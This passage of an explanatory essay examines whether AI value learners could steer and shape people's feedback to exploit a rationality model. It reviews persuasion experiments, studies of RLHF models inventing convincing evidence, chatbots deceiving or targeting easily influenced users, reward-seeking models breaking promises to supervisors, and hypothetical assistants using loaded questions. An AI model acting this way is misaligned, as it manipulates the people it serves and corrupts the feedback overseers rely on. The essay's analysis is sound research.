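The second experiment shows that information can still improve decisions. Practice with feedback raised test scores and average valuations about as much as the full lesson had, but it also cut the average gap by more than a quarter. It raised valuations for people who would have set them too low and left other people's roughly unchanged. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2022) report the same contrast in the published version of the study, where two lessons look equally good on conventional measures but only one reduces the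 average severity of errors. A designer who looked only at test scores could not tell the two lessons apart.

Conversations with AI provide similar evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers had AI systems talk people out of conspiracy beliefs under various instructions. Asking the AI to be brief roughly halved the length of the conversations without detectably weakening the effect. Only the instruction to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument clearly made a difference. If the facts are sound, people who change their minds in response to them are behaving as a designer would hope an informed person would.

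People are poor at telling whether the facts they are given are accurate, though. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also equally strongly associated with people feeling they had learned a lot. A learner that used this feeling to identify informed choices would therefore trust the choices of people it had misinformed.

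### Deliberate choices

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people who had good reason to argue well, including ordinary crowd workers, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win cash prizes. Members of the public rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

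AI moved people by about 14 points relative to the control group. The debaters moved them by 8.3 points, and none of the 275 people who argued in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Among people who initially opposed the policy they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of humans.

These conversations would pass many tests of deliberation. They lasted a median of 14 minutes, and people wrote replies, heard arguments and could object. A rule that counts any decision made after ten minutes of discussion as reliable would accept most decisions made in them. But support for the same policy could differ quite a lot depending on who had conducted the discussion.

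The AI's advantage is hard to dismiss as trickery because it may come from making more checkable claims. Unconstrained AI systems made about 37 such claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages of human length at human writing speed, they made about 12, and their advantage over debaters who had been practicing against the AI disappeared. Slower, shorter messages might also give people more time to think of objections, so the experiment can't isolate the number of claims as the cause. Either way, the other party can have more influence in a conversation that looks more informative because it contains more arguments.

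Google DeepMind researchers tested whether such influence depends on manipulative tactics. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, they recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to make decisions about public policy, investments or health supplements. One group read cards that favored one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a model that had a hidden goal. In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. In the other, they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

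In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two models were about equally effective, with no significant difference between them. Both did more than the cards to strengthen people's beliefs, reverse them and get people to sign a petition. A designer who tries to protect deliberation by filtering out guilt, fear and false urgency may therefore leave much of the influence in place.

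The results varied by topic. In the investment task, both models increased the share of people who put bonus money behind their chosen strategy, even though a quiz checked that participants understood the task. In the health task, the model without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen what people already believed. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. Talking to a model therefore doesn't reliably move people more than reading a one-sided text, and a learner would have to discover where it does.

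### Calm choices

Calm is harder to define than a passed test, since people who are neither rushed nor upset can still be in a state that affects what they choose. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. Some chose after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. For any given delivery time, the late-afternoon group was more likely to pick an unhealthy snack such as a Mars bar over an apple.

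The workers' present hunger was not a good reason to want a different snack in seven days, but this doesn't establish which choice was right. Someone choosing after lunch isn't influenced by hunger, and for the same reason may overlook how much a hungry person will enjoy the chocolate. If one snack were easier to supply, an assistant could steer the workers toward it by choosing when to ask, without using loaded wording.

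Drug cues provide a stronger case for trusting people in one state over another. Bernheim and Rangel draw on evidence that repeated use of an addictive drug damages the brain's ability to forecast rewards when cues associated with the drug are present. They conclude that choices made away from those cues, including advance commitments, are a better guide to the person's welfare. This is a good reason to prefer calm choices in this setting, because the cues trigger a known fault. But relying on choices made away from the cues does not protect against other kinds of influence on those choices.

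A delay can help people recover from persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In one experiment with real donations, an AI raised the average gift to a children's charity by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

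Most of the shift was therefore temporary, and a learner that asked again much later would have recorded different preferences. A rule based on ten quiet minutes would measure preferences when the influence was near its peak. A longer wait would help but not fully solve the problem, because part of the AI's effect lasted for months, and a learner in regular contact with someone could repeat the conversation before the effect wore off.

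### Persuasion in everyday use

Persuasion experiments put people into conversations they might never otherwise have. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much this matters by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

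Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds no evidence outside research studies of the effects those studies would predict.

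This is good evidence that an assistant can't easily change people's views in passing, but it is less reassuring about steering. The evenings assistant chooses a calm conversation over a hurried one once it can raise the share of people who ask for entertainment by just over 15 points. An increase of 1 point would be far too small, but 21 points would be more than enough. The comparison is loose, since the evenings example uses invented numbers and the other figures concern politics, but it suggests that the risk depends on whether the learner can get people into a focused conversation.

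A learner that treats deliberation as reliable has an incentive to arrange such conversations. People who would refuse to debate economic policy with a chatbot may happily accept an offer to talk through what they want from their evenings. A designer might even require that conversation, believing it makes the answers more reliable. Neither experiment tested an assistant that could arrange these conversations, so it is still unclear how often users would accept and how far they would move on questions about their own lives.

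Telling people that an assistant is trying to influence them might weaken its effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion on UK policy issues where earlier research had found AI especially persuasive. One version of the disclosure showed people the chatbot's instructions word for word before the conversation. But in *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. The studies differ in subject and in what they disclosed, so a warning may help in some settings, but the resulting choice may still not reliably show what the person wanted beforehand.

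### Measuring understanding directly

Elapsed time, quiz scores and the length of a discussion are popular markers because a system can observe them easily. Ambuehl and colleagues come closer to measuring what a designer cares about, because they check whether people's choices reflect an understanding of what they will receive. A value learner could do something similar by asking about the same choice in two ways and relying only on answers that agree.

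For the evenings assistant, this would reveal the effect of the loaded question, because many people would contradict themselves. The contradictions would show that something was wrong, but not which answer to use. The assistant could also avoid them by choosing two wordings that both favored entertainment.

Ambuehl and colleagues can resolve such conflicts because they have a benchmark. A promise of $20 on a certain date leaves little to misunderstand, so they treat people's valuation of the promise when it is described simply as the better one. The coffee mug has no equally plain description that could be used to choose between $3.12 and $7.12, and an evening of piano practice may not have one either.

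Practice with feedback changed even the financial benchmark, raising valuations of the simply described payments by 7 to 8 cents per future dollar, although these descriptions involved no compound interest. The researchers adjusted for this and still found a large improvement. An assistant with a stake in the result could try to close the gap by changing either valuation, without necessarily teaching anyone much. The rhetoric-only video narrowed the average gap from 24.4 cents to 19.8. Its viewers had learned far less about compound interest than people who saw the full lesson, so Ambuehl and colleagues attribute the narrowing to luck in which direction the video shifted valuations.

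## Have trained systems steered people's feedback in this way?

No published experiment appears to show a learner steering people into situations that its fixed rationality model treats as reliable and then shaping their answers. Several experiments show only one of these steps, some with feedback from real people.

The closest attempts at the full sequence use simulated people. The grid robots that Armstrong and colleagues trained choose which parent to ask, or avoid asking, based on which goal gives the most reward, but they can't change what either parent would say. Carroll and colleagues describe a robot working alongside a person who can deliver either plates or onions. In their model, people come to enjoy whatever task they do, and someone who cares only about onions can earn up to 2 points more. The robot can therefore gain by blocking the plates until the person gives up and delivers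 onions. This robot steers the person into a new situation and changes what they want, but it has no rationality model that treats behavior in that situation as better evidence.

### Choosing where to ask

Learners that choose their own questions already do a mild form of steering. A common rule is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain, which measures how far the learner expects the answer to change its probabilities. For a question *x*, it is

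$$\text{gain}(x) = \sum_h Q(h \mid x) \sum_r Q(r \mid h, x)\, \log_2 \frac{Q(r \mid h, x)}{Q(r)}$$

The inner sum measures how much one possible answer, *h*, would shift the learner's probabilities over the candidate reward functions *r*. The outer sum averages this over all possible answers, weighted by the probability the learner assigns to each. The result is the average drop in uncertainty, in bits.

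The formula uses only the learner's own model, so the person's actual reliability doesn't affect the result. Suppose Alice's assistant starts at 50:50 between the cafe and the donuts, and assigns β = 1 when she is rushed and β = 5 after ten minutes with both menus. It expects 0.16 bits of information from a rushed choice and 0.94 bits from an unhurried one, so it waits until she sits down. It would calculate the same figures even if ten quiet minutes made Alice choose at random. Overestimating β therefore leads the learner to seek unreliable feedback and then give it too much weight.

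Ghosal and colleagues studied both effects with simulated robots that had to learn how much each color was worth on a grid of colored squares. A robot could ask a person to demonstrate a route, choose between two routes, or say where along a route it should stop. Demonstrations were the most informative when people were reliable, because the person picks one route out of all possible routes. At low β, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations. Someone who picks almost at random from a huge set of routes will probably pick one that reveals little, but the robot can choose two routes for a comparison that distinguish well between its candidate color values. A robot that overestimates β will therefore tend to ask for demonstrations when it should ask for comparisons.

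The researchers then measured the two kinds of damage separately by giving robots the correct β either for choosing questions or for interpreting answers, but not both. In one test, comparisons were far more reliable than demonstrations (β = 10 against 0.1), but the robot assumed β = 1 for every type of feedback. Correcting the β it used to choose questions was particularly important in that test. In another test, demonstrations were the most reliable feedback and the robot overestimated β for every type. Correcting the β it used to interpret answers mattered more there, because the robot mostly asked for demonstrations even with the wrong β.

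Seven people also took part in a user study. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding if the person didn't press a key, while people could take as long as they liked over comparisons. The researchers estimated each person's β from four of the reward functions and tested whether using that estimate, rather than assuming β = 1, helped a robot learn the fifth. The estimate helped with demonstrations (p = 0.02) but had no significant effect with comparisons (p = 0.34). The clearest benefit came when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The sample is very small, but the result agrees with the simulations.

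This is evidence only about steering, which was useful here because a robot that accounted for people's unreliability in the rushed task could ask for unhurried comparisons instead. The robot, like the self-driving car that tested drivers' attention, had no incentive to push for a particular answer.

A bad model of people can also do harm without any steering. Laidlaw and colleagues trained Minecraft assistants with eight different models of the human player and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with rational or Boltzmann-rational players performed worst. So if an assistant with a crude human model performs poorly, that doesn't show it has learned to exploit the model.

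### Making people fit the model

Designers who know that people don't behave as their model assumes can change either the model or how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second approach with a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin, and gains 50 points for reaching its destination. They taught participants these rewards and asked them to compare pairs of short routes. People can compare routes by partial return (the points collected) or by regret (how far the decisions fell short of the best possible ones).

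The researchers tried to move people towards one basis or the other in three ways:

- They displayed each route's partial return or regret next to it, without telling participants to use the number.
- They taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities and had them practice using it.
- They replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

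| Intervention | People influenced | Control group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39 (return), 43 (regret) | 42 | Significant | Significant |
| Training | 10 each | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, then a different game | 10 each | 10 | Significant | None |
| Rewording the question | 9 each | 9 | Significant | Small, not significant |

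In the third row, participants learned a method in the delivery game and then judged routes in a spaceship game with different rewards. Training in regret didn't carry over to the spaceship game. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out, and participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating. The control group's answers were also fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

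Wording sometimes had unintended effects. In a version of the game with random jumps, the researchers wrote a question to push people towards a third basis, the change in a route's expected outcome. The question had no significant effect in that direction, but it significantly moved people towards regret.

The researchers also excluded participants who misunderstood the task or didn't pay attention. A value learner that relied on comprehension and attention checks would have treated the remaining participants as reliable, yet a few words in the question could change how they judged the routes.

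In these experiments the designers did the influencing. They tried to get people to apply their reward functions in the way the learning algorithm expected, without changing the reward functions themselves. Because the designers had assigned the rewards, they could check what the algorithm learned. In most cases, the influenced answers led to better driving than the control group's answers. People trained in partial return fitted that model much better, but the algorithm still learned comparatively poor reward functions from their answers. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of recovering a unique reward function under that model. A closer match between people and the model is therefore not enough to show that the algorithm has learned what they want.

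The same tools would be riskier if a learner used them. The displayed numbers came from the true reward function, which a learner outside the laboratory doesn't have, so it could only display numbers based on its current guess at that function. If people followed those numbers, as the participants tended to, their answers would confirm the guess, and the learner could choose whichever guess was easiest to satisfy.

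A learner that controls which question people answer could also steer their feedback. Suppose its fixed model treats every choice as a judgment about points. The learner could ask which path reflects better decision-making whenever people's honest answers, misread as judgments about points, would favor a convenient reward function. It would not need to change what anyone wants. Nobody has tested a learner with this kind of control, and one rewarded only for accuracy might use it to improve its estimates.

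### Winning approval without doing better

The best evidence that training can shape the feedback of real people comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models to answer questions about long passages, arguing for each answer, and to write programs. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The 35 people who judged answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten who judged programs were students with programming experience. All were paid more for correct judgments.

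| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, scored by a model of careful human judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, scored by a model of general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, scored by two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

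The outputs were barely more correct after training. On the passages, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The researchers used a standard training method and hadn't asked for this behavior.

Evaluators didn't become careless either. They used the full three minutes on the passages before and after the model's training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. A learner that used time spent or number of checks to estimate reliability would have given slightly more weight to the worse judgments.

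Feedback can mislead a learner even when people judge correctly. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a language model whose better answers to certain prompts tended to include the word "AI", while its worse answers tended to leave it out. People who pick the better answer will therefore usually pick the one with the word. In a survey, human judges preferred an answer with the word over one without it in 36% of comparisons, and the reverse in 1.3%. The researchers trained a reward model on another language model's judgments, which showed the same pattern. Further training against that reward model raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. In other versions, selecting the highest-scoring answers amplified brand promotion, sexism and statements about self-preservation.

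More careful judges would probably not have prevented this, because they would have picked the better answers even more consistently. The model influenced the feedback through the options it gave people to compare. But Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and bias into the model themselves. Their experiment shows that RLHF can amplify such a link, but it didn't test whether a model would learn to create one to influence its training.

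Attempts to remove shaping can push it into forms that are harder to notice. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to filter harmful conversations out of their chatbot's training data. The chatbot then stopped telling simulated users that failed bookings had gone through and learned to talk them out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce harmful behavior in therapy-style conversations, although it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests.

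### Moving people before influencing them

One of Wen and colleagues' findings looks like steering followed by shaping. Before training, the model's programs were divided into clear parts, so evaluators could often spot the mistake by reading the code. After training, its wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators resorted to writing tests, and some of these programs passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program was more convincing than the original model's, even though it passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%.

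So the evaluators had switched from a method of checking that might have caught the error to one that didn't. But training can't have rewarded the model for causing this switch, because no evaluator took part in training. The model's score depended only on whether each program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. More likely, the code became harder to read as training continued because nothing in the score favored readable code.

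In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot raised its ratings by steering users into a different situation. The simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. It gained because users were happier when they gave their later ratings. The training process gave those ratings no extra weight, and no rationality model treated happy users as more reliable. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic.

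A system may not need to steer people if it can recognize those who are already easy to influence. Williams and colleagues ran a version of the therapy-style conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior. The chatbot learned to identify these users from hints about their character and encourage their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If a learner gave extra weight to calm or well-informed users, the system could use signs of calm and understanding in a similar way, and save its most persuasive behavior for the people whose answers counted most.

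Limits in training methods may partly explain the lack of evidence for the full sequence. Steering improves a rating that comes several turns later, so training has to link that rating to the earlier move. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and produced no more harm than training on conversations of one or two turns. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over longer conversations improve.

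### Approval and regret in real conversations

Measuring how often people welcome influence from an AI system or come to regret it requires data from real users, not simulated ones. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They used automated classifiers to flag conversations that might lead people to believe false things, hand over moral judgments, or let the assistant make personal decisions for them. The most common serious risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

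The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions flagged as moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice in ways that conflicted with their values. Some of these users had sent messages the assistant wrote for them, then said that the words didn't sound like them or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

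A value learner could therefore use people's regret to correct some of its mistakes, but not all of them. People can notice that a message damaged a relationship, but they have no reason to regret a false belief while they still hold it, and most of the users in this group continued to believe what the assistant had told them. A learner that relied on complaints to find its mistakes would keep treating these users' approval as reliable.

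This is weaker evidence about what caused the approval. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and the researchers couldn't see how the same people would have rated a different reply. Users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, so the assistant didn't have to steer them. Some may have wanted to defer to it.

The effect also did not clearly carry over into a model used for training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then had a preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, pick the best of up to 32 replies to each prompt. This selection did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. The preference model did not consistently reward such replies, though raw thumbs-up ratings might have.

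### Is this just reward hacking?

Reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, can explain almost all of these results. Wen and colleagues describe their own findings as reward hacking. When they trained models on actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. A flawed score was therefore enough to make the models shape people's feedback, without any special treatment of calm or careful judgments.

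Exploiting a rationality model is a kind of reward hacking in which the flaw is the rule about when behavior reveals preference. To distinguish it from reward hacking in general, researchers could train two copies of an assistant with the same simulated users and let both decide when to ask for feedback. One copy would be scored as if all answers were equally reliable, and the other as if calm answers were more reliable. If the second copy calmed people down more often and then used more loaded wording, the weighting would be the likely cause. If both behaved alike, general reward hacking would be the better explanation.

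Training may also teach systems to work out what will score well and aim for it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It differs from ordinary reward hacking, in which a system can repeat a trick that once earned a high score without representing the score at all. A reward-seeking system should change its behavior when its beliefs change about the grader, the automated process that scores its work.

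The researchers tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other set reversed these. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

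| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Similar tests with harmless coding-style choices showed the same trend, though its strength varied between tasks. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The model's behavior changed comparatively little over training when the documents set two of these other parties against each other. Reward hacking may also encourage reward-seeking. An open-weight model trained in how to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

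These experiments use automated graders, and in none of them does a system steer or shape people. They matter here because a reward-seeking assistant could produce a manipulative reply without first discovering it by trial and error. If the assistant learned, perhaps from published documentation, that its developers gave more weight to feedback from calm users, it might start looking for calm users immediately.

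## Can any hand-written rationality model leave nothing to exploit?

A designer who found an assistant exploiting its rationality model would probably start by rewriting the model. If the assistant asked loaded questions, for example, the new version could stop treating the answers as reliable. Whether rewriting can ever leave the assistant nothing to exploit depends on what the assistant can do, as well as on what the designer knows about people.

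### How much a model leaves open

A rationality model has exploitable slack when a learner can choose between two courses of action that lead people to behave differently in a trusted situation, the model doesn't allow for the difference, and the learner's score changes as a result. The size of the slack is the most the learner can gain by switching from one course of action to another:

$$\text{slack} = \max_{a,\,a'} \sum_h \big[P(h \mid a) - P(h \mid a')\big]\, V(h)$$

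The maximum covers pairs of actions, *a* and *a′*, that produce the same trusted situation and that *Q* interprets identically. *V*(*h*) is the reward the learner expects under *Q* if it does whatever looks best after the response *h*. When there are two possible answers, the slack is the change in how often each is given, multiplied by the difference in their values. Loaded wording raises the share of calm people who ask the evenings assistant for entertainment (E) from 30% to 90%. An E is worth 9.9 to the assistant and a request for piano lessons (H) is worth 0.99, so the slack is 0.6 × 8.91, or about 5.35.

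Two kinds of model have no slack whatever the rewards are. One sets β to 0 everywhere and so ignores behavior. *V*(*h*) is then the same after every answer, so the learner gains nothing by changing answers, but the learner also learns nothing and serves shows to everyone. The other kind is exactly right about every influence the learner can exert. If such a model treats two questions the same way, people with a given preference answer them the same way, so there is no shift.

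Even a learner with no slack can behave badly. Suppose the evenings assistant's model includes that 90% of people answer E to the loaded question regardless of what they want. Asking that question and keeping people hurried then both score 5.00, while asking the neutral question still scores only 3.66. The assistant will ask the neutral question only if the designer also corrects the starting probability of E from 50% to about 30%. The neutral question then scores 3.63, and the other two plans score 2.96.

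### Why behavior can't supply the right model

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner can't work out the right rationality model just by watching people. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behavior and contains all of the person's biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person if together they produce everything the person does. The proof assumes that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation wouldn't help.

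Any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the observed behavior. Alice's eating donuts is compatible with her loving them, hating them or caring only about stamps.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. They then describe three absurd explanations that fit any behavior:

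- **Fully rational.** The reward function gives 1 for whatever the person actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the highest reward.
- **Fully anti-rational.** The reward function gives −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the lowest reward.
- **Indifferent.** The person wants nothing, and the planner simply outputs their behavior.

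To see why these are nearly as simple as any explanation can be, start with the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. Applying its planner to its reward function produces the behavior, which takes only a short extra program. Another short program turns the behavior into any of the three absurd pairs. Each of them is therefore longer than the simplest explanation by at most a fixed amount, which is small in any ordinary programming language:

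$$K(\text{absurd pair}) \le K(\text{simplest pair}) + c$$

Here *K* is the length of the shortest program and *c* is the length of the conversion steps.

A similar trick reverses any sensible explanation. Starting from the correct account of Alice's preferences and biases, we can flip the sign of every reward and have the planner flip the signs back before using them. The new account predicts the same behavior, and its program is barely longer. Simplicity therefore gives a learner almost no basis for concluding that Alice wants to be healthy, rather than that she wants to be ill and systematically acts against that goal.

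Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to contain the size of every bias. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would need to reproduce such details and classify them as mistakes. This part of their argument is a conjecture, and it is less convincing. Human behavior is complicated, so a complicated account of it could still be the shortest one. The argument may also prove too much, since someone could just as easily divide physics into empty laws and a set of starting conditions that lists every event. But the sign reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity can't identify what people want.

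The theorem doesn't imply that every hand-written model leaves something to exploit. A designer could write down the right planner, but would have to learn what it is from something other than behavior. Getting it exactly right would also be difficult. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that fully explaining how preferences produce behavior would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. They expect some error to remain in every model, except possibly in very narrow domains.

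The theorem also shows that a model can predict people perfectly and still mislead the learner. The evenings assistant believes that a person wants shows if reminded of a hard week and lessons otherwise, which is an explanation that treats the person as fully rational. This explanation accounts for the difference between the questions, so it has no slack by the definition above, but it still leads the assistant to give the reminder. To prevent this, the model must be right about both how the reminder affects answers and whether it affects preferences, but behavior can test only the first.

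Giving the learner several explanations to choose from doesn't necessarily help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that is almost sure of a person's real reward function but assigns a small probability, ε, to the person truly wanting whatever the agent makes them pursue. The agent may still override the person's preferences if the new goal is easy enough to satisfy. In the evenings example, suppose the person almost certainly wants lessons, worth 1, whether or not the assistant reminds them of their week. If the assistant assigns a probability of ε to the reminder making them truly want shows, worth 10, then giving the reminder has an expected value of 10ε, and the assistant will give it once ε passes 10%, because that value then exceeds 1. Armstrong and Mindermann note that there is no theoretical limit on how successfully an agent could manipulate people's actions.

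### One more marker

Suppose the designer changes the rule from "trust calm answers" to "trust calm answers to questions that aren't framed". The assistant can't directly observe whether a question is framed, so the rule needs an observable sign, such as the question coming from an approved list or a classifier rating its wording as neutral. The assistant could then ask an approved question right after playing a trailer, or save it for the most tiring day of the week. The designer could rule out both, but the new conditions would also rely on observable signs, and the assistant may be able to produce those while influencing the answer in some way the rule doesn't mention.

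A repair that identifies the right influence but underestimates it can also fail. Suppose the new model assumes that the loaded question makes half of people answer E regardless of what they want, while the other half answer as accurately as before. An answer of E then raises the probability of E to only 66%, and the loaded question's score falls from 9.01 to 6.07. That still beats the 5.00 for keeping people hurried, so the assistant asks the loaded question anyway. The two plans would score the same only if the model assumed that the wording sways about 83% of people.

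Each repair also leaves the learner with less usable evidence. A rule with twenty conditions will reject many sound answers because the person was a little tired or had recently seen an advertisement. If the designer keeps adding conditions, the model gets closer to one that ignores behavior, which leaves nothing to exploit because it learns nothing.

This argument from markers is weaker than a theorem, because the assistant may not always have another way to influence people. An assistant that can only ask one fixed question, at times a random number generator picks, has no second course of action to compare, so its slack is zero even if its model of people is badly wrong. Some markers are also harder to exploit than others. "The assistant has had no contact with this person for a month" restricts what the assistant does, whereas "the person is calm" describes a state that the assistant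 can bring about in many ways.

A claim that a model leaves nothing to exploit therefore assumes both that nothing the model omits affects people's answers and that the designer has considered everything the learner can do. The second assumption can become false even if the model stays the same. A product update might give the assistant new courses of action by letting it choose when to ask questions, remember earlier conversations or speak aloud. A more capable assistant might also find persuasive wording that its predecessor could have used but never discovered. Experiments have shown that even people's calm, informed and deliberate choices can be influenced, so a designer can't assume that these three conditions cover everything that matters.

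### Regret and other assumptions

If behavior can't distinguish between explanations, a value learner needs an added assumption to choose between them. Armstrong calls this a normative assumption, and one of the first he proposed was that people's statements of regret are accurate. His essay *Normative assumptions* points out that regret is one of the main reasons people attribute particular preferences to themselves. Someone who says "I shouldn't have done that" probably wanted something other than what they chose. If they regret not stopping to think, they are also identifying a fault in their planner.

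Regret could correct the evenings assistant where its fixed rule can't. If someone asks for shows on Tuesday and says on Sunday that they wish they had practiced the piano, the assistant has a reason to doubt Tuesday's answer, however calm the person was when they gave it. But a statement of regret is also behavior the assistant can influence. The assistant could end each evening by telling the person how much they deserved a rest, and ask about regrets only then. People also won't express regret about a false belief they still hold. Using regret as evidence still makes exploitation harder, because the assistant has to shape two statements made days apart.

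A broader assumption is that people's statements about their values are accurate unless other statements show otherwise. For example, people could label a large collection of statements as honest or misleading, and the learner could use the labels to decide what to believe. Armstrong objects that the labels are human answers too, and may contain the same biases. He thinks a definition of human values built this way would be somewhat useful but "probably has some hideous edge case failures".

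He then asks how people tell biases from preferences, and compares three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, people in a quiet university room offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. In the second, they offer more to a seller who compliments them than to one who insults them. The third repeats the second, but the organizers broadcast the exchange to the world. People's offers vary in all three, but Armstrong classifies the variation in the first as a bias, in the third as perfectly rational, and in the second as somewhere in between.

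Armstrong argues that a relaxed, formal setting removes the emotions and social pressures that might justify the difference. The buyer has nothing at stake except the product, so a higher offer after a random number must be a mistake. This conflicts with a rule that treats calm behavior as the best evidence of preference, because in his example people agree most readily in the calm setting that the behavior doesn't show what someone wants.

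Armstrong suggests that people first identify the emotions and the stories about themselves that they care about most, and train an AI system to recognize these before it interprets what they say about their values. He admits that this still relies on human answers, and that different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently. Another of his essays, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, explains why better prediction wouldn't settle such disagreements. People can attribute preferences to someone because they want to satisfy those preferences, not predict behavior, so two people can predict someone's behavior equally well and still disagree about how to help.

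Evidence about how someone reaches a decision might narrow the possibilities. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who stays in against a confident opponent. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. If an observer could see that her decision depended on the odds calculated from the cards, the first explanation would be much more plausible. But the observer would need to know which part of her brain represents those odds, and finding that out is also a hard problem.

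### How small the slack can be

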